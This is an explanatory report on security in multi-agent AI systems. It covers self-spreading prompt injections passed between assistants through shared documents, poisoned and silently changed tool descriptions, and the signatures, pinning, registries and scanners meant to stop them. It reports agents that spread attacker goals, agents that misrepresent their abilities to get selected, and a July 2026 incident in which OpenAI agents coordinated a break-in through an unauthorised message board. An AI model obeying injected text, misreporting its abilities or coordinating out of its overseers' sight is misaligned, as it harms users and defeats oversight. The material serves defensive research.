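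*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) is the most detailed recent measurement. It simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, each with a personal assistant. The assistants had private memories and could not contact each other directly, but only read and wrote the documents that their users exchanged. The study put a malicious instruction in one document and counted an assistant as infected if its memory retained the attacker's goal. An infection from that document is one hop, an infection from a document later written by an assistant infected at the first hop is two, and so on.

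| Model | Assistants infected | Runs reaching at least one hop | At least two hops | At least four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% |

In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three malicious documents, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on Luna and 90% to 100% of those running on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One document kept infecting readers for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. The researchers conclude that resetting an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, because the next infected document can reinfect it. To undo the effects, responders would have to clean both the memories and the documents, including copies users have sent elsewhere.

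These results show what a determined attacker could achieve under favourable conditions. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model, which took 4,002 development runs for Luna. They stopped tuning it for Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when about 20% of attempts reached a second hop. They expect the attack would have succeeded with a larger budget, but they are extrapolating from Luna. The main experiments also relied on assistants being able to contact a service run by the attacker, which strict limits on outgoing connections would prevent.

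*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker spread. It studied teams of six coding agents and tracked ideas that one agent persuades others to adopt and pass on. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 never adopted an ideology of AI supremacy, while Gemini 3 Flash and two other models sometimes did. When the first agent could reach only one colleague, who then had to convince the rest, the idea usually spread no further. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune.

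The idea in *Mind Viruses* spread through persuasion, so every agent had a chance to reject it, whereas the assistant took the document attack for a routine step in preparing a file. Both studies found that stored files keep the infection going. In *Mind Viruses*, agents wrote the idea into their memory files, where it remained after the researchers cleared the agents' contexts.

### What the epidemic models assume

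Several papers borrow the reproduction number, *R*, from epidemiology. It is the average number of new agents that one infected agent infects. An outbreak tends to grow if *R* is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), an infected agent reaches *k* others and infects each with probability *p*, which gives

*R* = *k* × *p*

If every agent reads every post on a forum, *k* is the number of agents minus one. With 51 agents, a probability just above 2% raises *R* above 1.

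The formula assumes that each infection is independent and that the links between agents branch like a tree, so two infected agents never reach the same target. These assumptions can hold only early in an outbreak. In the large simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, *R* was 1.3 to 2.1 for agents infected early and fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. Infections grew roughly linearly, by about one agent every two time steps, rather than exponentially, as the simple model predicts.

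The formula also gives every infected agent the same number of contacts, *k*. In the simulated offices, however, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. When spread is this uneven, the average *R* is a poor guide to any single outbreak, because many will die out and a few will become large. The unevenness also helps defenders, who can start by checking the most widely read documents.

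Every assistant in a given simulation also ran on the same model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* warns that identical models remove the variation in *p* that would otherwise slow the spread. A compromise might therefore spread more slowly in a real office that uses several models than it did in these simulations.

An outbreak can grow in a mixed population of agents even if no single kind of agent could sustain it alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with two kinds, using numbers invented for illustration. An infected agent of kind A infects on average 0.75 others of kind A and 0.40 of kind B. One of kind B infects 0.55 of kind A and 0.45 of kind B. The growth factor is below 1 for each kind alone but 1.09 for the two together. If two companies each ran one kind and monitored only their own agents, both could conclude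 that the outbreak was dying out while it was growing.

### Whether more agents means more checking

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams of agents often check less than a single agent does, even though each extra agent could be another chance to catch a mistake. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to weigh catching nearly every case against keeping costs down, because they could not fully do both. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

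With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models. A model's performance alone, or in a team on one task, therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team of its copies will behave on another task.

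Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it endangered patients and to try to fix it. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across all the models and shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The link was weaker for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

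Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when their instructions were to look for safety problems in the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped more. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

The study had no attackers, and all the agents were cooperative and ran on Claude models. The results support giving one agent clear responsibility for the whole result, but they don't show that a safety lead would spot a malicious tool description or resist one that it read. A lead that can edit everything would also be a valuable target for attackers.

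Later agents sometimes stop an attack, as the ANP results in Agent-Canary-MAS show. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026) reports a small example from a group chat on an old Llama model, where one agent revealed a secret and the two others didn't repeat it. But that was a single case, and not repeating a secret is easier than noticing that another agent has passed on a false approval.

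### What has happened outside the laboratory

OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its automated attack-testing system had found prompts that made agents copy the prompts into emails and files. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effect beyond simulated tool calls. According to *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026), the company found no sign of such prompts in real security incidents. OpenAI now includes self-copying prompts among the attacks it trains future models to resist.

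Attackers have tried to reach agents through public posts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The count does not measure how many agents obeyed the instructions or passed them on.

The largest known case of agents joining in one another's unsafe behaviour involved no outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board during a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation in which METR and Redwood, two AI safety organisations, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 that took part in the attack. The case shows that agents on real infrastructure can coordinate on a large scale through an unapproved channel. Nobody has established how so many of them found the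 same board, so the behaviour may not have spread from a single agent.

None of these cases began with a poisoned tool description or Agent Card. The experiments on self-copying instructions mostly started with a document, an email, a message or an agent's own instructions. The closest case to a registry attack is in *AgentWorm* (2026), where one version of a self-copying attack spread in a skill package and its text stayed almost intact from one agent to the next. Once an agent has accepted an instruction, where it came from may matter little to later agents, so the measurements of later hops are probably relevant to metadata attacks too, though the first hop could be quite different. A poisoned tool description can also reinfect an agent in a way that a single email can't, because the host reads the description again whenever it refreshes the tool list. If responders clean the agent's memory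 but leave the server connected, the next refresh can restore the attack.

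## What signatures and fixed versions can prove about a tool

When a host refreshes a tool list, it can check whether the descriptions still match the approved ones. People may call a tool that passes this check "verified", but the word can mean several things. The table lists six properties it might refer to, roughly from easiest to hardest to establish.

| Property | Question about the weather tool | What could answer it |
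|---|---|---|
| Known publisher | Does it come from the company it names? | A signature and a trusted key |
| Unaltered content | Is this exactly what the publisher released? | A hash or a signature |
| Approved version | Is this exactly what the user or company approved? | A record made at the time of approval |
| Code that matches the description | Does the software do what the text says, and nothing else? | Inspection and testing |
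| Safe behaviour | Does it handle the user's location properly? | Testing, and limits while it runs |
| Safe behaviour with other tools | Can its text change where the email tool sends messages? | Checks on the whole system |

Cryptography can establish the first three properties almost with certainty, as long as nobody has stolen a key. It can't establish the others, because they depend on what the software does and how a model reacts to text. A tool can also be safe without having the first three, as when an anonymous developer publishes a weather server that may be perfectly safe.

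### Hashes, signatures and lock files

A file's hash is a fingerprint computed from its contents. A client can store the hash of an approved file and check it later to see whether the file has changed. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash using SHA-256, a common hash function. A hash doesn't show who made the file, but a digital signature can, as it does for Agent Cards.

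Version pinning means using one exact version until someone decides to change it. A version number alone is a weak pin because the publisher chooses it. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* allows a registry entry to identify a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) by a tag, such as 1.0.0, or by a digest, which is a hash. A publisher can usually move a tag to another image, but a digest matches only one image.

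A lock file, like those in npm projects, pins every package a server depends on, including indirect dependencies, usually by hash. Without one, a server whose own version never changes can still pick up a malicious package the next time someone installs the server.

### When a description changes after approval

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration of a rug pull in which researchers connected a malicious server to a client that also had a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server showed a harmless instruction when the user installed it and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The client then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages without asking.

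*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, that would catch changes to a tool's definition. Each publisher signs the tool's definition, gives it a version number and lists the permissions the tool needs. Any change requires a new signed version.

Suppose a user approves the weather tool on Monday. The client stores the tool's identifier, its version, the permissions and a hash of the definition. On Thursday the client refreshes the list, and the description of the location field now asks for more personal data than before. An ETDI client would take these steps:

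1. It checks the signature with the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. It looks up the version that the user approved on Monday.
3. If the version number is the same but the hash is different, it logs possible tampering and asks the user to approve the tool again.
4. If the version is newer, it asks the user to approve the new version. If the version is older, it logs a warning, and a policy decides whether to allow it.
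5. If the tool passes, it stores the new version, hash and permissions for next time.

Asking the user in step 3 seems too lenient, and rejecting the tool would be safer. Under ETDI's own rule, changed text must have a new version number, so a mismatch means that the publisher broke the rule or that someone else is using the key. The client should also refuse older versions by default, because an attacker could resend one that has a known flaw and a valid signature.

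ETDI requires the signature check to happen before the model sees the tool, and the comparison with Monday's version has to happen then too. The hash should cover everything the model might read, including the descriptions of individual parameters. If the client asks the user about a change, it should show the old and new wording side by side, because few people will remember what they approved on Monday.

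The client is really applying two tests. If *d* is the definition it receives today, *s* the attached signature, *PK* the publisher's public key, *H* the hash function and *h* the hash stored at approval, the tests are

signature test: Verify(*PK*, *d*, *s*) = true

pin test: *H*(*d*) = *h*

They catch different things:

| What happened | Passes the signature test? | Passes the pin test? |
|---|---|---|
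| Someone without the key changed the definition | No | No |
| The publisher changed the definition and signed it | Yes | No |
| A thief signed a new definition with a stolen key | Yes | No |
| An attacker resent an older signed version | Yes | No |
| The definition was already malicious at approval | Yes | Yes |
| The publisher changed the server's code only | Yes | Yes |
| A link in the definition leads to new content | Yes | Yes |

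A signature alone doesn't stop a rug pull, because the publisher holds the key and can sign the harmful version too. Comparing the new version's hash with the stored one reveals the change.

### What passes both tests

A publisher can sign a description that was malicious from the start, and the client will then preserve the malicious text. Bhatt and colleagues present ETDI as a defence against tool poisoning, but they use that term for a tool that impersonates a trusted one, which is closer to tool squatting. A signature helps against impersonation, but it would not have stopped the addition tool in Invariant Labs' demonstration if the attacker had published that tool under their own name.

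Changes to the server's code can also go undetected. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that has permission to use the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks later, its publisher changes the code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them, but keeps the same name, description and version number.

Their remedy is to include in the signed definition a hash of the service's API contract, the document that lists the requests the service accepts and the format of its replies. The hash would reveal a change to the contract, but a publisher can change what the code does without changing the contract. For example, a weather service could start selling its users' locations while still taking in a city and returning a forecast. The publisher also supplies the hash, so a dishonest publisher can change the contract and leave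 the old hash in place.

A client can pin the code of a local server by hashing the package. Roughly half of the servers in the official registry are available only remotely, so the client never receives their code and can't pin it this way. In July, MCP also dropped the sessions that could tie a client to one running copy of a server. According to Model Context Protocol, any request can now reach any copy. This makes large services easier to run, but even an honest company may answer two calls with different versions of its code while it rolls out an update.

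In AIR's demonstration, the skill's file never changed, but the web page it linked to did. A hash of the file covers the page's address but not its contents. The client could also store a hash of the page, but it would then have to ask for approval whenever the page changed, and the link was presumably there so the author could update the instructions.

### The cost of asking again

ETDI's re-approval prompts could become a burden. A user with ten servers of the median size Afsar found would have about 80 tools. If publishers edited each description four times a year, the user would get about 320 prompts, nearly one a day. Most would be for harmless edits, so the user would learn to click "yes". Jamshidi and colleagues cite this kind of consent fatigue as a reason approval dialogs protect users less than they should.

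The ETDI paper is inconsistent about which changes to a tool's definition require a new version. It first says that any change does, but its security analysis mentions only changes to security-relevant parts, such as permissions and the parameter schema. A client that followed the narrower rule would ask the user for approval less often, but it would ignore changes to the description, which contains the malicious text in most known attacks.

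Pinning also blocks good updates along with bad ones. Many ClawHub skills already rely on packages with publicly known flaws, and strict pinning would keep those versions in use for longer. A pinned version can also disappear, as when a developer removed a tiny npm package called left-pad and disrupted thousands of other projects (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025, *AgentHub*). A company that pins a tool should therefore keep its own copy and have someone watch for security fixes.

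Bhatt and colleagues also note that publishers would have to manage keys, that checks would delay each call, and that ETDI would help little until many publishers and clients adopted it. They provide demonstration code but no measurements of how many attacks ETDI stops, how much delay it adds or how users respond to the prompts.

### Approving a tool once for a whole company

A company can reduce the number of prompts by reviewing each tool once for all its employees. Narajala and colleagues proposed a registry for this in April 2025. It follows the "zero trust" principle of trusting no agent or tool by default and continuing to check those already admitted.

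Only an administrator can add a tool or an agent to the registry, after a security review or approval by two people. An agent has to log in before it can search the registry, and it sees only the tools that company policy might let it use. The registry can sign the metadata it returns, so an agent can verify that it came from the registry. If a tool turns out to be malicious, the administrator can deactivate its entry and cancel the associated credentials.

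One of their examples shows why a central copy of the metadata is useful. An insider edits the description of a legitimate tool that aggregates sales data to say that the data should also go to a supposed backup service. Agents that read the description directly from the server would believe it. With the registry, they would read the version the administrator approved.

The registry also gives each tool a trust score, for example from 0 to 100, and an agent can refuse tools below a minimum. The score depends on whether the tool is up to date, whether its components have known vulnerabilities and how quickly its publisher has fixed past ones. It can help identify neglected software, but a malicious publisher could get a high score by keeping everything up to date. Narajala and colleagues leave the formula and its weights to future work.

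Their design assumes an honest administrator. This is a large assumption, since their own example of the fake code-analysis server involves a rogue one. Approval by two people would help, but they present it only as one possible procedure. They also acknowledge that the central services could become a bottleneck and a single point of failure. They describe a way to build the registry but leave simulated attacks and performance tests for later.

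Pautsch and colleagues propose AgentHub, a public registry that extends a similar idea beyond a single company. Each version of an agent has a manifest, a structured file that lists its abilities, permissions, addresses and components. The registry stores each manifest under its hash, so a client can recompute the hash and detect any change. Signatures apply to the hash.

AgentHub adds two kinds of record:

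- **Evidence records** link a claim about an agent's ability to a test. Each one names the exact version tested and stores the method, inputs and results, so that someone else can run the test again.
- **Lifecycle records** show when a version became active, deprecated, retired or revoked, and why. The registry can only add to this log. It must not return a retired or revoked version when a client asks for an agent.

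Evidence records are the most promising part, because they could support claims that a signature can't. But the hash covers only the manifest, not the running agent. If the agent's owner replaces the model behind it, the old test results will still match the manifest, even though the tests were run with the previous model.

The published evaluation covers only how well AgentHub finds agents. Pautsch and colleagues set up eight A2A agents in four pairs with overlapping abilities and wrote 24 requests, each with one best answer. Searching the agents' cards by keywords and meaning put the right agent first for 83.3% of requests and took 0.57 seconds. Adding interviews, in which the system questioned the leading candidates, lowered that share to 73.6% and took 101 seconds. The interviews increased the share of requests with the right agent in the top three from 95.8% to 98.6%.

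The drop amounts to two or three wrong answers in only 24 requests, so it could be chance. But Pautsch and colleagues observed agents misrepresenting their abilities to get selected, which is a reason not to treat an interview as evidence. They planned to add signature verification in early 2026 and to test attacks on the registry that summer.

### How much a signature check adds

Jamshidi and colleagues measured the effect of signatures. They simulated a company assistant with six tools, including ones for email and protected files, and ran it on three models. The attacker could change the tools' descriptions but not their code, and made subtle changes, such as adding a phrase that encouraged the model to include employee details.

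The defence has three layers. A signature check rejects a description that has changed since registration, a second language model looks for suspicious meaning, and fixed rules block explicitly risky patterns while the assistant runs. The table shows how the defence performed against poisoned descriptions.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Tasks completed | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MCP safeguards | 41.2% | 93.5% | 4.83 s |
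| Signature check | 47.0% | 91.8% | 5.07 s |
| Fixed rules | 51.5% | 87.1% | 5.47 s |
| Second language model | 63.6% | 81.2% | 5.87 s |
| All three | 72.2% | 78.4% | 6.45 s |

Signing added little overhead but blocked only about six more attacks in a hundred, which is expected if most of the poisoned descriptions were malicious from the start. The full defence blocked far more but reduced the share of completed tasks by 15 percentage points. This may be partly because honest publishers also use suspicious-sounding language. The researchers found phrases they considered risky in 24.5% of 420 tool descriptions from public examples and templates.

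In a separate test with more realistic descriptions, the full defence blocked 74% of rug pulls, and 15% led to an unsafe call. This result is harder to explain, because a strict signature check should have stopped every description that changed after signing. The check would miss a change only if the attacker could sign the new text, so its protection depends on who holds the key. If the company signs the text it has approved, the publisher can't replace it, but if the publisher signs, the check offers no protection from that publisher.

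The exact figures are also uncertain, since one table gives the second language model a false-positive rate of 18.8% and another gives 28.2%. The defences rank in the same order in the main results and a follow-up test, so the conclusion that signing adds little against descriptions that are malicious from the start is more reliable than any single percentage.

### Stolen keys and the root of trust

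Someone who steals a publisher's private key can sign anything in that publisher's name. *ETDI* and *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) both rely on the key not being stolen. The second paper assumes that the key is kept in a hardware security module, a device that uses a key without revealing it. It also uses a transparency log, a record of signed items that nobody can edit without being detected. The log can help publishers notice releases they didn't make, but only after those releases are out. The paper's guarantee explicitly excludes malicious components that the system already trusts, so it doesn't cover a dishonest publisher.

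Pinning limits the damage from a stolen key because clients that wait for approval keep the old version. Clients that update automatically receive the thief's version at once. The publisher then has to revoke the key, and every client has to learn that it was revoked. In the version of ETDI that uses OAuth, a common standard for granting access, an identity provider can revoke a tool's credentials centrally. AgentHub would need to spread a revocation to every site that copies its records, and Pautsch and colleagues plan to measure how long this takes.

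Somebody also has to decide which key belongs to the weather company. All the other checks rely on this decision, which is called the root of trust. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that public keys could come with the host application, from a trusted registry, or through a public key infrastructure, in which recognised authorities vouch for keys. Each option gives someone the power to exclude honest publishers or let in impostors.

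The official MCP registry relies on GitHub and the domain name system instead of creating a new authority. Someone who logs in through GitHub as "alice" can publish only under names beginning with `io.github.alice/`, and the owner of example.com can publish under `com.example` (Model Context Protocol sets out both forms). This proves that the publisher controls the account or domain. It doesn't establish who Alice is, and anyone who takes over her account can publish as her.

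The registry also checks that a package and its entry refer to each other. An npm package must contain the server's name in a dedicated field, a PyPI or NuGet package must include it in its README, and a container image must carry it as a label. This prevents a stranger from listing someone else's package as their own.

### What MCP requires today

In January 2026, *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) named the lack of capability attestation, or proof of what a server is able to do, as one of three weaknesses in MCP's design. It called for a revision to make attestation mandatory, but the revision of 28 July did not do so. The changes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) include stricter login rules, which help a client confirm that it is dealing with the right login service, but nothing on signing or pinning tool definitions.

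The table summarises what the specification's page on tools has to say about integrity.

| Matter | Position in the July 2026 revision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, hash or version number for a tool | The definition has no field for them | Left to implementers |
| Comparing a new description with the approved one | No rule | Left to implementers |
| Announcing that the tools have changed | Servers notify clients that have subscribed | Recommended |
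| How long a client may reuse a tool list | Every list states a lifetime | Required |
| Offering different tools to different clients | Forbidden by connection, allowed by login permissions | Required |
| Annotations, such as "read-only" | Clients distrust them unless they trust the server | Required |

The change notice helps honest servers keep clients up to date, but a malicious server can choose not to send one, so a client has to compare the definitions itself to detect a rug pull. The rule against varying the tools by connection is useful because it forbids a server from showing a reviewer one list and a victim another. A client can't detect a violation alone, but two clients with the same permissions could detect one by comparing hashes.

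Model Context Protocol requires clients that connect over the web to reject a tool in one situation, when the tool has an invalid setting for copying parameters into web headers, such as a badly formed header name. Clients may still accept a tool whose description has changed completely since the user approved it.

The official registry requires a hash for only one of the five package types it supports, a bundle format called MCPB. The publisher supplies a SHA-256 hash of the bundle, which the registry doesn't check but clients do before installation, according to the documentation. This protects users if someone replaces the file on GitHub but can't edit the registry entry. Other package registries have their own protections. For example, Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires a signature on every file, and npm supports signatures too, according to Pautsch and colleagues.

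None of these hashes covers the tool descriptions that a running server sends, because the official registry doesn't store them. While the registry was being planned, Antanavicius said on the project's behalf that it would defer countermeasures against tool poisoning until after the first version, according to Socket, a software security company.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a security extension that would add stronger checks for deciding which servers to admit. Its author has submitted a companion proposal to the MCP project, but that proposal is not among the changes listed for July.

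The NSA published its guidance two months before the revision, but its criticism of approvals still applies. The agency warns that a trusted server can often gain new abilities or access to new data without new approval, and that users are often unaware of the change. It advises organisations to add controls beyond the protocol's own, choose servers that are still maintained, and give new servers their strictest code review.

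The NSA also recommends running servers locally where possible and listing them in an internal registry. This may be its most useful advice for protecting integrity. A company that runs the weather server itself can hash the package, keep the approved copy and decide when to update. If it connects to the publisher's remote server instead, it can pin the description, but the publisher can still change the code at any time.

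## What inspecting a tool before use can and cannot show

A company that keeps its own copy of the weather server still needs a good reason to approve it. Signatures and hashes don't show whether the code does what the description says, whether the tool is safe, or whether it stays safe when an agent uses it alongside other tools. Reviewers try to answer these questions in five main ways.

| Method | What it examines | What it can miss |
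|---|---|---|
| Text scanner | Names, descriptions and parameter schemas, searched for known patterns | Anything in the code, and any wording outside its patterns |
| Model-based reviewer | The same text, and sometimes the code, judged by a language model | Text that misleads the reviewing model |
| Static program analysis | Source code, without running it | What the agent will pass to the tool |
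| Dynamic program analysis | The tool's actions during a test run | Anything the test doesn't trigger |
| Formal analysis | A simplified mathematical model of what the tool can do | Anything the model leaves out |

An outside reviewer has fewer ways to inspect a remote server, because the reviewer can read its descriptions and examine what it returns to test calls but cannot read its code.

### Searching descriptions for warning signs

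Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the agent frameworks they examined checks descriptions. They also built a simple scanner that a framework could run when it first loads a tool. It flags encoded content, unusually long descriptions and text that resembles an instruction to the model. They ran it on the 95 tool descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public MCP servers.

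| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-like text | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded content | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| Unusual length | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The first check did all the useful work. The other two added three false alarms without catching a single extra attack.

Six of the nine false alarms were descriptions that named another tool on the same server. Honest publishers do this to help the model choose, for example by pointing it to a better tool for text files. Shadowing attacks also name other tools, so a rule that looks for such names can't distinguish honest descriptions from attacks.

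The 7.2% false-alarm rate is per description, and the median server in Afsar's sample had eight tools. If the errors were independent, about 45% of harmless servers of that size would have at least one flagged description. The true share is probably lower, because one author's writing style is likely to trigger several flags on the same server. Still, a company that rejected every server with a flag would turn away many honest publishers.

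Some of the 25 scenarios that got past the scanner delivered the attack outside the description, for example in a tool's results. The others put it in the description in a form that the scanner's patterns didn't cover. New patterns would help with the second group until attackers changed their wording, but each one could flag more legitimate text. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend scanning only as a partial control, alongside checks for changed descriptions and checks on tool results.

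### Altered servers with unchanged descriptions

Cisco's widely available MCP scanner did worse in a test reported in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers made 82 malicious versions of real MCP servers and had an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 use them in isolated containers. They counted a session as malicious only if their recordings showed that the attack had taken effect. They then ran the scanner on each session's tool list.

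The scanner flagged 116 of the 731 malicious sessions (15.9%) and 16.3% of the 1,140 other sessions, so a flag did not indicate whether an attack had taken effect.

Two details of the set-up weaken this result as evidence against the product. King and colleagues used only the scanner's pattern rules and left its model-based reviewer off. The 1,140 comparison sessions also include some with altered servers whose attack never took effect, and a flag on one of those could be a correct warning. The test was also smaller than the number of sessions suggests, because many sessions used the same altered server and the same rules always produce the same result for the same tool list.

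According to King and colleagues, one of two causes of the misses is that the scanner's rules depend on particular phrases from published attacks, while the test descriptions conveyed similar instructions in other words. Better rules or a model-based reviewer could reduce this problem.

The other cause has no such remedy. In 52 of the 82 altered servers, the researchers changed only what the server did and left its tool list identical, byte for byte, to the original. A scanner that reads only the tool list has to give both versions the same verdict. Even a perfect one could identify at most 30 of the 82. (That proportion reflects the attacks the researchers chose to build, and real attackers may choose differently.)

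Scanning a server's metadata also doesn't help against attacks that arrive another way. In 2,068 of the 4,047 sessions in the full collection, the attack came through a file, a web page, the agent's memory or the user's own request, so there was no MCP server to scan.

### Analysing the code

The tool list can't reveal a change in the code, so the next step is to read the code itself. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing detectors identify malicious tools from their code. They assembled 1,300 small malicious tools, 100 for each of 13 harmful behaviours, such as stealing files, deleting records and monopolising a processor. They also added malicious functions to 5,727 real tools that otherwise worked as advertised. For comparison, they set aside 4,846 unaltered real tools from 1,147 code repositories.

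Three of the six detectors are conventional. VirusTotal combines the results of many antivirus scanners, while Bandit and Semgrep search source code for risky patterns. The other three, from Tencent, Cisco and Ant Group, are designed to check agents' tools and use language models to examine the code, descriptions and other metadata. The table averages the miss rates over the 13 behaviours and pools the false alarms from all the repositories.

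| Detector | Small malicious tools missed | Altered real tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | nearly 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | under 1% |
| Ant Group MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Flagged by any of the six | 26% | 8% | 66% |

Together, the six detectors flagged 92% of the altered tools and 66% of the harmless repositories, counting a flag from any one detector. Malicious tools were therefore only about 1.4 times as likely as harmless ones to be flagged. Hu and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 81.4% for the combination, which is lower than the 86% that flagging every sample would have achieved, because most of their samples were malicious.

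Some of the flagged "harmless" tools could have been malicious but unnoticed. To check, two of the authors read 200 randomly chosen tools that the combination had flagged. They found no explicit malicious behaviour, so most of the flags were probably false alarms.

Cisco's scanner flagged only 7 of the 1,147 harmless repositories, so a flag from it was strong evidence, but it missed most of the malicious tools. Suppose 16 of 10,000 tools are malicious, the rate researchers confirmed in a survey of two skill catalogues. At the detection rates for altered tools, Cisco's scanner would find about 6 of the 16, with around 60 false alarms. All six detectors together would find about 15, with more than 6,500 false alarms. A registry could review the flags from Cisco's scanner by hand, but not those from all six detectors.

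Cisco's scanner caught 95% of the small tools that sent their input to an outside address, but none of those that inserted false records into a database. Sending data to an unfamiliar address looks suspicious in almost any program, whereas many database tools are meant to add records. Whether adding a record is harmful depends on what the tool claims to do and what the user wanted.

Hu and colleagues therefore suggest analysing a tool's text and code together and looking for contradictions. For example, a tool described as only looking up customers should not contain code that adds them. This is the most direct way to answer the first question, whether description and code agree. Supplying both to a model is not enough, though, because the three agent-specific detectors already examine both, and each missed about 63% of the altered tools. The description must also be precise, since one such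 as "manages customer data" would cover looking up, adding and deleting records.

The researchers generated the malicious code for this test, and the test covers only Python tools with public source code, so the rates could be different in real campaigns. The survey of two skill catalogues found that real attackers often leave the code alone and put harmful directions in a skill's written instructions.

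Running a tool in isolation can reveal behaviour that is hard to recognise in its source, but a short run can miss behaviour that depends on a specific trigger. Most of the unconfirmed skills that the survey's researchers rechecked contained triggers that their test did not activate.

### Asking a language model to review the tool

A language model has an advantage over fixed patterns because it can recognise a harmful instruction in unfamiliar wording. The best of SECCARD's model-based reviewers caught nearly all the manipulated Agent Cards in its tests. The three agent-specific detectors did less well on tool code, although different models or instructions might do better.

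A reviewing model also has a weakness that a pattern scanner doesn't, which *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls trust inversion. The reviewer may judge a skill by reading its specification, the same text that the agent later follows. The attacker writes that text, and so supplies both the skill under review and the grounds for approving it. A specification that presents copying a password as a routine compliance step may persuade the reviewer for the same reason that it persuades the agent.

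Attackers can also adjust their wording until it passes inspection, as Hu and colleagues point out. None of the tests in this section accounted for that, so a determined attacker would probably do better than these figures suggest.

### What a formal proof covers

SkillFortify, a formal analysis tool that Bhardwaj first published in March 2026, is meant to prove that a skill can't exceed its declared permissions. Such a proof would give more assurance than a detection rate.

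The proof divides what a skill might use into eight kinds of resource, including files, the network, the command shell and databases. For each of them, a skill has one of four levels of access:

none < read < write < admin

The author declares the levels the skill needs. SkillFortify then infers the levels from the skill's contents, using deliberately cautious rules. A web address implies at least read access to the network, and a shell command implies write access to the shell. The skill passes if, for every resource *r*,

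inferred level(*r*) ≤ declared level(*r*)

A weather skill might declare only read access to the network. If its instructions include a command that uploads a file, the inspection infers higher access levels for the network and the shell than the skill declared, so the skill fails the inspection.

The main theorem is that a skill with no violations never exceeds its declared access. The proof shows that the inferred access levels are at least as high as the access the skill actually uses in any run, and that the declared levels are at least as high as the inferred ones.

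The second step is a simple comparison that a computer can make without error. The first step can fail, because it holds only if the rules recognise every relevant action. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the list of modelled behaviours is incomplete, and that skills which build an address or command while running may need a different kind of analysis. This is a large exception for skills written in prose, since the agent often composes the command itself from the instructions.

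The theorem also needs a declaration to compare against. OpenClaw's marketplace doesn't require one, and an MCP server declares the format of its inputs and outputs but not the access it needs.

A skill can declare its access accurately and still do harm. Bhardwaj writes that, within the limits of the model, a skill that passes the check cannot exfiltrate data. This claim seems too strong for a skill that has a legitimate reason to send data. An email skill must declare write access to the network, and the proof does not limit what the skill may write in the emails.

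Under a second theorem, a sandbox would block a running skill from taking any action beyond its declared permissions. Bhardwaj presents this as a specification for future work, because SkillFortify doesn't include the sandbox.

SkillFortify's test results are much better than those in Hu and colleagues' table. It found 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. SkillFortify combines its formal model with a search for known dangerous patterns, and pattern matching alone found all 250, so the results mostly measure the pattern matching rather than the proof. An extra check on how information flows through a skill fired 44 times but added no detections, which Bhardwaj reports as a negative result.

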